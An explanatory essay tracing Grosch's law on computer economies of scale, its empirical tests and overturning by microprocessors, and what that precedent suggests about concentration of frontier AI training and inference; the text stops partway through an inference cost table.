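# Grosch's law, its overturning by cheap computers, and what the precedent says about the concentration of AI

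## What did Grosch's law say, and why did it favor large central computers?

According to Grosch's law, the power of a computer at a given date rises with the square of its cost, so twice the money buys four times the computing. Small, cheap machines eventually overturned the law, and people now cite that history as a precedent in arguments about AI. A few companies run today's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date) in their own data centers, and some people expect this concentration to give way to diffusion, the spread of the capability to many holders, as happened with computing power.

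Herb Grosch (1918–2010) trained as an astronomer and joined IBM in 1945. By his own account on Columbia University's page about him, he was the second scientist the company hired. He later worked for General Electric and the National Bureau of Standards and, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch*, was president of the Association for Computing Machinery from 1976 to 1978.

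In a later column, *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled first plotting the law on a piece of scrap graph paper in 1949 or 1950, two or three years before mass-produced computers reached customers. He included every way of calculating he could think of: hand work with log tables, desk calculators, IBM's punched-card machines, relay calculators, and early electronic computers such as ENIAC. The evidence was thin. He had no speeds yet for the machines that became the UNIVAC I and the IBM 701, and his costs for the one-off machines were "the wildest kind of guesswork". The fastest methods were also mostly the newest, so nobody could tell from the plot how much of the saving came from size and how much from better technology.

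Grosch published the rule in 1953, in a paper on the digital computer as a research tool. *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, a 2025 post by Derek Jones on The Shape of Code, reproduces the passage. Grosch wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator had once cost a cent and now cost more like four, while the big machines did a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. From this he drew a "fundamental rule" that more speed gives "added economy only as the square root of the increase in speed", so a machine had to be a hundred times as fast to calculate ten times as cheaply.

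### The arithmetic

Write P for a machine's power, in operations per hour, and C for its cost. The law is then

P = kC²

where k is a constant that depends on the state of technology. Divide cost by power and you have the cost of a single operation, C/P = 1/(kC). To express this in terms of speed, rearrange the law as C = √(P/k) and substitute, which gives C/P = 1/√(kP). So the cost of an operation falls as the square root of power rises. For it to fall to a tenth, √P must rise tenfold and P a hundredfold. The faster machine costs ten times as much as the slower one and does a hundred times the work.

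Grosch's own figures are consistent with the law. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost four cents, a hundred times what it cost on the big machine, so by the law the big machine should be 10,000 times as fast. If the big machine does a million multiplications an hour, the desk calculator does a hundred, or one every 36 seconds, which is a believable pace for a clerk who has to key in both numbers and write down the answer.

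Economists call it an economy of scale when unit cost falls as a plant gets larger. In Grosch's law, the strength of this effect depends on the exponent 2. A more general form of the law is P = kC^a, where a is the scale exponent. If a is above 1, large machines are cheaper per operation, and if it is below 1, small machines are. If a is exactly 1, size makes no difference to the cost per operation.

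The practical force of the law shows up when a buyer thinks of splitting a budget. Suppose C dollars go on n equal machines instead of one. Each costs C/n and so has power k(C/n)², or kC²/n². Multiply by n machines and the total is kC²/n. Two machines give half the power of one, and ten give a tenth. With a general exponent the total is kC^a × n^(1−a), so at a = 1 the n drops out and splitting loses nothing. If a budget of $1 million buys a single machine with 100 units of power, the same money buys:

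| Machines bought | Total power, exponent 2 | Total power, exponent 1 | Total power, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at $1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 at $500,000 | 50 | 100 | 141 |
| 4 at $250,000 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 at $100,000 | 10 | 100 | 316 |

The exponent-2 column shows why firms would gain by sharing a large computer. Ten firms that each spend $100,000 get one unit of power apiece. If they pool the money, they get 100 units, or ten per firm, at no extra cost. This advantage holds only if the large machine is kept busy, since idle capacity saves nothing, and if the overhead of running it for ten customers does not cancel the gain.

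The law favored mainframes, the largest and most expensive class of general-purpose computer. Minicomputers were smaller and cheaper, and microcomputers, each built around a processor on a single chip, were smaller still. According to Grosch's law, neither should have had much of a future as a way to buy raw computing.

The law compares machines on sale at the same date and does not predict progress over time. Better technology raises k, so machines of every size give more computing for the money. The Shape of Code post points out that the observed fall in the cost of computing over time is separate from the claim that cost falls with machine size. Computing could get cheaper every year whether the exponent was 2, 1 or one-half.

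Writers also sometimes state the law backwards. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review of the physical and mathematical limits on computers, associates an N-fold improvement in performance with an N²-fold increase in cost. That is a scale exponent of one-half, shown in the last column of the table, and it would make large machines very poor value. A machine ten times as fast would cost a hundred times as much under Markov's version, compared with about 3.2 times as much under Grosch's. The mistake is easy to make because Grosch's sentence contains a square root and relates speed to economy, while most later versions relate power to price.

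### The computer utility

By the mid-1960s engineers could pool many users' demand on one computer through time-sharing. Each user worked at a terminal connected by telephone line, while the machine switched rapidly among their jobs. If large machines really were so much cheaper per operation, a company could run a very large one and sell computing over the wires, as electric companies sell power. This plan for a "computer utility" raised the question of whether government should regulate such a company as it did electric and telephone companies.

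The question fell to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service in the United States. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the bureau that oversaw telephone companies, had come to think that customers would want to connect computers and terminals to the network in ways that AT&T, the dominant telephone company, would resist. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*, he wanted a regulator for once to "be out in front" instead of dealing with problems afterwards. In November 1966 the FCC opened what became known as the Computer Inquiry.

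Most of the FCC's inquiry concerned what telephone lines cost, who could attach what to them, and whether telephone companies should be free to sell computing. But the Commission also asked whether computer services that used the lines should be "free from, or subject to, Government regulation" (*Interdependence of Computer and Communication Services and Facilities*, 1970). Sixty parties sent in about 3,000 pages of answers, which the Commission hired the Stanford Research Institute to digest.

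For an economist, the regulatory question was whether computing was a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. The idea dates back at least to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1848 that London could have cheaper gas and water if rival companies did not duplicate each other's works, and that competition in such trades gave way to monopoly anyway. The usual remedy is for the state to grant one company an exclusive franchise and limit it to a reasonable profit. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, set out two tests for applying that remedy to computing. The service must be a necessary one, which Selwyn thought nobody could now deny, and unit costs must keep falling as the plant grows. Policy should steer toward a regulated monopoly if unit costs kept falling and protect competition if they did not, so the choice depended largely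 on the scale exponent.

### Selwyn's test

Lee Selwyn wrote the study as a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, and MIT's time-sharing project issued it as a report the following year. He had some involvement in the dispute, having helped to prepare the computer manufacturers' submission to the FCC. For the hardware, he relied on Grosch and on Kenneth Knight's regressions of computer performance on cost. He admitted that prices might reflect what manufacturers chose to charge for power rather than what a machine cost to build, but he thought enough suppliers were competing by then to discount this.

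Hardware is only part of the bill, though. A computer center also pays for programmers, operators, keypunching, air conditioning, tapes and cards, and if those costs ballooned with the size of the machine they could cancel Grosch's advantage. Selwyn looked at 1,039 installations in the federal government and related total operating expenses, X, to the rent on the machine, R. The fitted line was

ln X = 1.90 + 0.766 ln R

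which means that expenses rose as about the 0.77 power of rent. Doubling the rent multiplied expenses by 2^0.766, or about 1.7. Put that together with Grosch's law: a machine with four times the power rents for twice as much but costs only 1.7 times as much to run in all, so the full cost of an operation falls to about 43 percent of what it was, where rent alone would fall to 50. The overheads of a large center, which one might have expected to count against it, made its advantage bigger. At installations with no more than two computers the exponent was lower still, at about 0.71.

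On average, total expenses came to about $6 for every dollar of rent in the smallest class of installation and about $1.80 in the largest. The fit looks almost perfect, but Selwyn drew the line through the averages of eight size classes rather than through the 1,039 individual installations, and averaging removes most of the scatter. This part of the study shows that running costs rose more slowly than rent. It did not measure computing power, so the rest of the conclusion depends on the hardware law being right.

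Selwyn reasoned that if large computers were so much cheaper per unit of computing, users should favor them, yet the great majority of installed computers were fairly small. To study what buyers chose, he adapted a method from the economist George Stigler, who argued that the efficient plant size in an industry is the one that survives, because owners have to bear every real cost, including those that accountants don't record. Stigler tracked which sizes gained or lost share over time. Computers changed too fast for that, so Selwyn used data from a single point in time on nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries and compared industries with large establishments to those with small ones.

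Without economies of scale, a plant twice the size needs twice the computing and gets a computer twice as powerful. With economies of scale, the smaller plant already has a more powerful computer than it strictly needs, because the bigger model is so much cheaper per operation, so the step up to the larger plant's computer is smaller. Selwyn found that doubling the average size of establishment went with only about 35 percent more computer power. The exponent for rent was even smaller, around 0.15, which means about 11 percent more rent for the doubling. He concluded that users were acting as if large machines were worth the money.

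That conclusion is weaker than the federal cost figures. Selwyn counted each computer as a separate plant, even where one firm owned several. A large manufacturer that bought five medium-sized machines instead of one giant would produce the same flat relationship, even though its choice would be evidence against economies of scale. His list of computers also covered large installations better than small ones, and the structure of an industry explained only about 40 percent of the variation in computer size. The chapter's appendix reports that in the 13 industries where more than a quarter of the applications were analytical, such as engineering design and simulation, computer power rose nearly in proportion to establishment size, with an exponent of about 0.9 to 1.0. By Selwyn's own test, that means no economies of scale. Thirteen industries are too few to settle the question, and the margins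 of error are wide, but he passed over the result, remarking that his original conclusions stood.

### Why most machines were small anyway

Selwyn gave several reasons for the popularity of small computers that Grosch's formula leaves out. The first was that managers wanted control. They liked the prestige of owning a computer, worried about the security of records held on somebody else's, and wanted the machine to be free when they needed it. Computing was a small part of a company's expenses, and one application might already have justified the purchase, so few managers saw much reason to save a little money by sharing with other firms, some of which might be competitors.

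Switching to another type of computer was also expensive. Selwyn guessed that more than 100,000 distinct applications were in use, and nearly all of them, even payroll programs, were tailored to their owners. A program written for one type of machine would usually not run on another. Even FORTRAN, a programming language with an official standard, differed between machines because manufacturers added their own extensions. Firms that had paid for their programs therefore stayed with the machines that ran them, even when another machine would have been cheaper.

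Sharing also added costs. A machine that serves many users needs extra hardware to keep their work apart, and Selwyn reported that this hardware could cost more than the basic processing capability. The software for one large time-sharing system might cost $6 million. Customers also had to pay for a terminal and a telephone line.

As computing became cheaper, the telephone line to a central computer made up a growing share of the cost of using one. Dunn, in *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services*, a summary of the Stanford work for the FCC, reported that the cost of computers had been falling by about 25 percent a year. The cost of a telephone line had hardly moved in a decade, and Dunn projected that it would fall by perhaps 30 percent over the next. Even for a long-distance call, more than 80 percent of the cost was in the local plant, where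 engineers saw little room for savings. After ten years of those trends, a service that had spent $100 on computing and $20 on its line would spend about $6 on computing and $14 on the line, and a central machine's advantage would apply only to the $6. Dunn expected a somewhat smaller shift, because customers were asking for more elaborate systems and several users in one building could share a faster line.

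Selwyn advised removing the obstacles to sharing and leaving the utility for later. Operators of shared centers should guarantee the privacy of their clients' files and accept liability for leaks and late work. Software should be protected by copyright or patent, and manufacturers should stop making hardware buyers pay for programs they did not want, so that a software industry could spread development costs over many customers. Telephone companies should let customers attach their own equipment and split the cost of a line.

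He reached no firm conclusion about the computer utility. The best size of computer seemed to be at least as large as the largest then on sale, but nobody knew how much larger, or whether the costs of sharing would overtake the savings first. Regulation would be justified only if efficient machines proved far too big for any single user. "The computer utility, if it comes at all", he wrote, would come from advances in building and running large systems.

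The parties to the FCC's inquiry were less hesitant and agreed, according to History of Computer Communications, that data processing did not have the economies of scale of a natural monopoly such as a telephone exchange. This can be reconciled with Selwyn's results. An electric generator of efficient size could serve a city of a million people, but a large computer served only one big firm or a modest number of small ones. The country therefore had room for many machines of the best available size under different owners, who could each enjoy Grosch's savings without having a monopoly. Accordingly, the rule that the Commission proposed in April 1970 restrained the telephone companies. It barred AT&T's Bell System from selling data processing and let other carriers do so only through separate companies with their own books, staff and facilities.

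## Was the law ever true, and how did small computers overturn it?

Selwyn took the hardware half of his argument partly from Kenneth Knight, a Stanford business professor whose 1966 and 1968 articles tested Grosch's law on hundreds of machines. The law held up well in those years when judged by the prices customers paid. By the mid-1980s it no longer held across the whole market, although it still seemed to hold among machines of the same kind.

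### Knight's test

Knight had no standard speed test, so he calculated each machine's power from its specifications. *The Economics of Computers* (Sharpe, 1969) explains that he worked out how many typical operations a machine could do in a second, allowed for the time it spent waiting for tapes and cards, and multiplied the result by a factor for memory. He did this separately for scientific and commercial work, which use different mixes of instructions. Based on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other people who knew computers, he made power rise with the square root of memory in scientific work and with the cube root in commercial work.

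For cost he used rent, and he fitted the line

ln C = c + b ln P

where c could take a different value in each period. This dealt with the trouble in Grosch's original plot, where the fastest machines were also mostly the newest. Better technology changed c, and b measured the effect of size alone. The scale exponent is 1/b, so Grosch's law requires b to be 0.5.

Knight's first study covered 225 computers that came out between 1944 and 1963. For 1950–62, he found that b was 0.519 for scientific work and 0.459 for commercial work, so the scale exponents (1/b) were 1.9 and 2.2. His second study covered 111 computers from 1962–66 and found higher exponents of 3.1 and 2.5.

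An exponent above 2 means that size brought larger savings than Grosch had claimed. At 3.1, doubling the budget multiplies power by about 8.6 instead of 4. Derek Jones refitted Knight's data in 2016 and concluded, in Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, that the law had broken down by 1963. That is fair if the law means an exponent of exactly 2, but a buyer in 1965 had even more reason than before to prefer a large machine.

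Jones's exponents were close to Knight's for the later machines, at about 2.9, and for early commercial work, at 2.38 against Knight's 2.18. For early scientific work he got 3.56 against Knight's 1.92, and nothing he tried lowered it. Jones wrote that either he or Knight had made a big mistake, unless Knight had used different figures from the ones he published.

Part of the gap may come from how Knight handled scatter. He regressed cost on power and then inverted the result, which gives a higher exponent than regressing power on cost. In a simple regression the two answers differ by a factor of r², the share of the variation that the line explains. If r² is 0.8, the same points give an exponent of 2.5 by Knight's method and 2.0 by the other. In his first study, Knight reduced the scatter by dropping machines that fell well short of the line for their year and refitting it, but in his second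 he kept them all. Some of the apparent rise during the 1960s may therefore come from the change in method, and Jones's 3.56 may have a similar cause if he kept the machines that Knight dropped. Knight also assumed that b was the same in every year of a study. Jones reported in his later post on The Shape of Code that fitting the years separately gave results that were not close to Grosch's law.

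Sharpe describes two other tests that did not use Knight's formula. Martin Solomon compared five models of IBM's System/360, a family of computers from one maker and one generation, so differences in technology mattered much less. He found exponents of 2.0 for multiplying matrices and 2.1 for taking square roots, but 1.6 for a broader scientific mix and 1.5 for scanning the fields of commercial records. Susan Allerdice and two colleagues used published times for six complete jobs, on 9 to 77 machines each.

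| Test | Scientific or processor-heavy work | Commercial work |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 1950–62 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Knight, 1962–66 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Solomon, System/360 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Allerdice and colleagues | 2.0 to 3.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

Every exponent is well above 1, so large machines were cheaper per operation in all of these studies. The size of the advantage varied between studies, and it was usually smaller for the routine commercial jobs that occupied many computers. In Allerdice's data, the exponent for sorting was only 1.4.

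The advantage also disappeared for the most powerful computers. Knight noted that the computers of the SAGE air-defense system, the UNIVAC LARC and IBM's Stretch each set a record for power, but cost considerably more per operation than other machines. Buyers got the best value from a large machine that was less powerful than the record holders.

### Prices and production costs

All these tests rely on prices, because reliable figures for what a computer cost to design and build were not available. Selwyn had admitted this weakness in his own study. Sharpe thought price was a fairly good guide to what a machine was worth to its buyers but a poor guide to what it cost to manufacture.

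A seller with some market power charges a larger markup where customers are less sensitive to price. In the standard formula, the ratio of marginal cost to price is 1 + 1/e, where e is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is −2 for small computers and −5 for large ones, the maker will charge twice the marginal cost of a small machine but only 1.25 times that of a large one. Large machines will then look 1.6 times better value, relative to small ones, than their production costs justify.

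Manufacturers may also have set prices by the law itself. Grosch conceded this in his column, writing that the line had fitted for decades "not entirely because it was used for pricing", which made it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whatever the reason, the big machine was cheaper per operation for a customer in 1965, but whether computing was a natural monopoly depends on production costs. A pattern created by pricing could also last only until a competitor found a way to sell small machines for much less.

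Knight's memory factor raises a separate problem. Two identical machines put in one box and counted as a new computer would cost twice as much as one and have twice the speed and twice the memory. Sharpe pointed out that a measure that multiplied speed by memory would credit the new computer with four times the power, and so confirm Grosch's law even though the machines had only been combined. Knight's formula gives memory less weight, but for scientific work it would still give 2 × √2, or 2.8 times the power, and a scale exponent of 1.5. Some of this credit may be deserved, because a machine with a large memory can run problems that a small one would have to break up. But Solomon found an exponent of about 2 on two of his four tests using a measure with no memory factor, so Knight's formula cannot account for the whole effect.

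### One law for each class of machine

The next round of studies no longer found a single relationship between price and performance across the whole market. In *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* (1979), Cale, Gremillion and McKenney predicted a system's price from several hardware features at once, and judged single measures such as Grosch's law too oversimplified to be meaningful. They found a stable market for large general-purpose computers, where hardware predicted price well, and a newer, unsettled market for small business systems, where it did not.

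Phillip Ein-Dor then sorted computers by size and power. In *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985), he reported that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. Kang, Miller and Pick extended his analysis in *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986) and found evidence that the slope differed from one class to another. In *Economies of scale in computing* (1987), Mendelson found constant returns to scale, a scale exponent of 1, across the 1980s market as a whole, and thought the finding important for decisions about whether to centralize.

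Ein-Dor and Mendelson could both be right if, to take an invented example, power were kC² in each of two classes but k differed between them.

| | k | Cost | Power | Power per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Microcomputer | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Grosch's law is exactly true within each class, so a microcomputer at twice the price has four times the power. But the microcomputer is still five times better value than the mainframe, because its higher k outweighs its smaller size. A researcher who ignored the classes and fitted one line to both machines would find a scale exponent of about 0.77 and conclude that large computers were poor value. If k for the microcomputer were 1,000 instead of 5,000, the same line would have an exponent of exactly 1, which is Mendelson's result.

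The small machine in the example has 1/200 of the mainframe's power, so its better value helps when a job fits on it or can be divided among several machines. Two hundred microcomputers match the mainframe for a fifth of the price if the work splits into 200 independent parts, as it might when 200 people each want to edit a document. If every step needs the result of the previous one, 199 of the machines sit idle and the job takes 200 times as long as on the mainframe. Sharpe had cited missile control as a case where a fast response might justify a machine with a worse cost per operation.

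These later studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Jones considers the public data after Knight's too sparse to show whether mainframes and minicomputers still had economies of scale, and he notes that critics attributed some of the published results to noise and to the regression methods. Researchers still had not settled on the right equation by 1992, when *Some new results in testing for economies of scale in computing* proposed a new one and applied it to the 1985 data and to data from 1988.

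### Why small machines improved faster

Small computers at first did far less computing per dollar than large ones. On Knight's figures for scientific work, a dollar of rent in 1965 bought about 100 times as many operations on the System/360 Model 75 as on the PDP-8, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced that year.

A sign that this would change had already appeared in 1966, when Fred Gruenberger compared power per dollar of rent over time and found that small computers had improved about a thousandfold in a decade and large ones about a hundredfold. Sharpe was unconvinced, because Knight's larger data set suggested that economies of scale were, if anything, growing. But if Gruenberger was right and small machines gained on large ones by a factor of ten every decade, they would have made up the PDP-8's hundredfold deficit in 20 years, or by 1985. This rough calculation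 combines two different measures of power, but the date falls in the years when Ein-Dor and Mendelson found the old pattern gone.

The main cause of the change was the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. According to *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year from 1958 until about 1972 and every 18 months after that. Smaller circuits run faster, and each one costs very little once a factory exists because the factory makes them in batches.

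In 1969, Sharpe expected chip makers to produce a few standard designs in very large numbers. The cost of processing a silicon wafer reportedly depended little on what was on it, so makers would want to fit on as many circuits as they could, but a new design might be expensive to start up. Suppose a chip costs $10 million to design and $5 a copy to make. Each chip then costs $10,005 at 1,000 copies and $6 at 10 million. This economy of scale depends on how many identical chips the factory sells, and small computers sell in far larger numbers than mainframes.

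The microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, gave small machines the full benefit. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021) traces it to 1969, when the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel for a set of calculator chips. Ted Hoff, the Intel engineer in charge, thought the design too complicated and proposed one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to any task. Intel had it working by 1971. One product could now serve thousands of different uses, which made it possible to sell the same chip by the million.

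Processor prices fell quickly. Intel's 8080 processor, released in 1974, had a list price of $360, but Ed Roberts, who ran a small electronics firm in Albuquerque, got it for $75 by buying in volume. That let him sell the Altair 8800, a computer kit, for $379 in January 1975. He had promised his bank 400 orders and received about 4,000. A year later Steve Wozniak built the first Apple computer around a rival processor, the 6502, which cost him $25 when an 8080 cost around $175. The Apple II followed in 1977 and came ready to use, with a built-in keyboard and programming language. Apple's revenue rose from $750,000 in that fiscal year to $983 million in 1983.

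Gordon Bell, who had run research and development at Digital Equipment, had a theory of how such classes of machine arise. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 20 percent a year, so after ten years it is about a tenth of what it was (0.8^10 is 0.107). That drop is enough to create a new class, with new suppliers and new uses. Bell and Gray put the original mainframes of the 1950s at about $1 million, the minicomputers of the 1970s at about $100,000, and the workstations and personal computers of the 1980s at $20,000 and $2,000. In 1975 Bell forecast that a time-shared system then selling for $1 million would cost $8,000 in 1997. The forecast proved accurate, but he did not foresee that mass production would push prices lower still and lead to sales of 100 million personal computers a year.

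### Grosch's defense

Grosch maintained that, despite cheap processors, his law still held for real work. In his column, about 25 years after he framed the law, he granted that a desktop minicomputer could be very fast and cost "practically nothing". But he argued that it would run out of numbers to work on in less than a second. To keep it busy, the owner had to add disks, more memory and printers, and then buy software to manage them. By then the $5,000 box had become a system that cost a surprising amount and ran well below its advertised speed.

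The early microcomputers support him on the first point. The Altair came without software, a keyboard or a screen, and its owner operated it with switches and read the results from a row of lights. Peripherals were also getting cheaper far more slowly than processors. Sharpe reports a study by Stein Skattum which found that the performance buyers got for their money rose about 100 percent a year for processors and memory, but only 13 to 20 percent for card readers, tape drives and printers. Over ten years at those rates, the price of a given amount of processing falls to about a thousandth of its original level while the price of peripherals falls only to between a third and a sixth, so the processor soon becomes a small part of the total cost.

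But that argument also weakens Grosch's own law. The square relationship was strongest for the processor. In Allerdice's tests, the exponents were nearer 1.5 than 2 for jobs that relied on tapes and files, such as sorting. If disks and printers make up most of a system's cost, and they cost about the same per unit of work on a large machine as on a small one, the exponent for the whole system falls toward 1. Cheap processors therefore took away much of the large machine's advantage, even for a customer who bought everything on Grosch's list.

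Software turned out differently from what he expected, because the economies of volume that had made chips cheap also applied to programs. The cost of a microcomputer program could be spread over thousands of customers, far more than a mainframe program had. Langlois notes that IMSAI sold about 13,000 machines between 1975 and 1978, each with a version of the same operating system, CP/M.

The studies of the 1980s do not settle the matter, because they did not measure what Grosch meant by real work. Ein-Dor studied the power of the central processor. According to Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), the performance figures in his data, like Knight's, came from weighted instruction timings. Ein-Dor and Feldmesser also modeled 209 systems from 1981–84 by their technical characteristics. Grosch could have replied that buyers care about the work a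 computer gets done rather than the instructions it executes.

A later test comes closer to his standard. Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond (2005), in *Enterprise computing*, compared server prices with performance on a benchmark that simulates business transactions, separately for each manufacturer's series. Some series showed economies of scale, some constant returns and some diseconomies. Prices rose most steeply for a given gain in performance at the high end, where Grosch's law would predict the best value. The prices excluded running costs, but even for business work the law now held only for some product lines.

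Jones says microprocessors won out over mainframe and minicomputer processors in the early 1990s. By 1996, according to Bell and Gray, a few dozen networked personal computers could handle a billion transactions a day, more than the largest cluster of mainframes. Transactions are easy to divide among machines because one customer's order seldom has to wait for another's. Scientific problems whose parts depend on each other were much harder to divide, and decades of work and billions of dollars in government funding had not solved this. For work that could be divided, a big computer was now a collection of small ones. Doubling the budget bought twice as many, or somewhat more with bulk discounts and fixed costs spread over more machines.

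## Does frontier AI have economies of scale like those Grosch described?

The data centers behind today's AI are also large collections of identical chips, so for the hardware alone the scale exponent is close to 1. Any advantage of size has to come from elsewhere, possibly from training (the one-time computation that produces a model), from inference (the computation done each time someone uses it), or from the research that makes both cheaper.

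### What a larger training run buys

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that typically gives the right token a 40 percent chance has a loss of about 0.92, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

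A scaling law relates the loss, L, to the number of operations spent on training, C:

L = AC^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, because text is never completely predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. The law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had no L₀ and an α of about 0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Later fits include L₀ and get a larger α. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use 0.155, at which ten times the computation removes 30 percent of the reducible error (the part above L₀).

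Under Grosch's law, ten times the money bought a hundred times the computing power, a scale exponent of 2. If we measure a training run's output as the reciprocal of its error, the exponent is only 0.05 on the 2020 figure and 0.155 on the newer one, so returns diminish steeply.

For computers, an exponent below 1 favored small machines because a buyer could split the budget among several and add up their output. Under the 2020 law, ten models trained on a tenth of the budget each would have about 12 percent more loss than one model trained on all of it. Combining the ten would not make up the difference, because they learn from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Anyone who needs the better model has to pay for the larger run, however little the extra money reduces the loss.

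It may still be worth paying, because a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Between those two models, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40 percent to 47 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison.

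Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the figures here come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, so a scaling law for loss would rank it above o1, but it scores 137, below o1.

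### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually let developers with small budgets, whom they call meek, catch up with the frontier. They imagine one developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run and another who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar every year and from methods that make each operation go 2.8 times as far. Effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. With α at 0.155 and a first run of 10^20 operations, the gap between their losses after t years is

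gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap opens, peaks and then closes. In the authors' model year 0 is 2017, and the formula gives:

| Year | Large developer's budget | Gap in loss | Small developer's reducible error, as a multiple of the large one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
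| 9 | $94 million | 0.10 | 5.9 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

The peak comes after 3.3 years by this formula, but Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* puts it at roughly five years, or about ten with an exponent close to the 2020 one. Actual budgets rose sooner than in the table. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020, a hundred times the table's figure for year 3. In the meek-models paper, larger head starts made little difference to the gap in the long run.

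The last two columns show that by year 9 the gap in loss has halved from its peak, but the small developer's model has almost six times the reducible error of the large developer's, and that multiple never stops growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that the forecast depends on which kind of measure people care about. It proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100 percent. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with computation, more slowly than log log C.

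Suppose a task takes n steps in a row and a model fails each with probability ε. It finishes half of such tasks when n is about 0.69/ε, so a model that fails 1 percent of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.17 percent can manage about 400. An engineer who checks the code every few steps would see little difference between the two models, since both are right more than 98 percent of the time, but one who wants to hand over a week's work would find that the better model can handle tasks about six times as long. Some rewards also go entirely to whoever is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if government contracts go to the best model, the frontier developer can win every one even if its lead shrinks every year.

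In 2026, spending is growing about as fast as the paper assumed. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these totals cover far more than training runs. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, has improved faster than the paper assumed. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that it improves about sixfold a year. If 6 replaces 2.8 in the paper's formula, the gap peaks after 2.4 years, provided that small developers also get the new methods.

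The pace has not stayed steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In the meek-models formula, the frontier's loss falls more slowly every year. The acceleration does not refute the scaling law, because OpenAI plotted loss against date, not against training computation, which is the plot Raschka would still like to see. Better methods or data could have made loss fall faster with α unchanged. But if OpenAI keeps those methods to itself, a developer with $1,000 gets none of the acceleration and the gap widens.

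Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their conclusion would hold for newer kinds of training. Their argument assumes that all models are approaching the same fixed target, human text. A model trained with reinforcement learning, or on data written by other models, can learn things that are not in that text.

### Where size does pay

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a model and $1 to serve a million tokens. A company that sells 100 trillion tokens has to recover $10 of development cost on every million, for a total of $11. At 10,000 trillion tokens, the total falls to $1.10. The same economy of volume made microprocessors cheap.

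Inference also has an economy of scale, which comes from batching. To produce one token, a chip reads the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory and does arithmetic with them. For a single user, the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. But one read can serve a batch of many users' requests, so each step takes as long as the read or the whole batch's arithmetic, whichever is longer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out this calculation for a model on one device.

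Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 4 trillion bytes a second and rents for $3.60 an hour. Reading all the parameters once takes 25 milliseconds. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, which takes 0.2 milliseconds at 10^15 operations a second.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
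| 1 | 25 ms | $25.00 |
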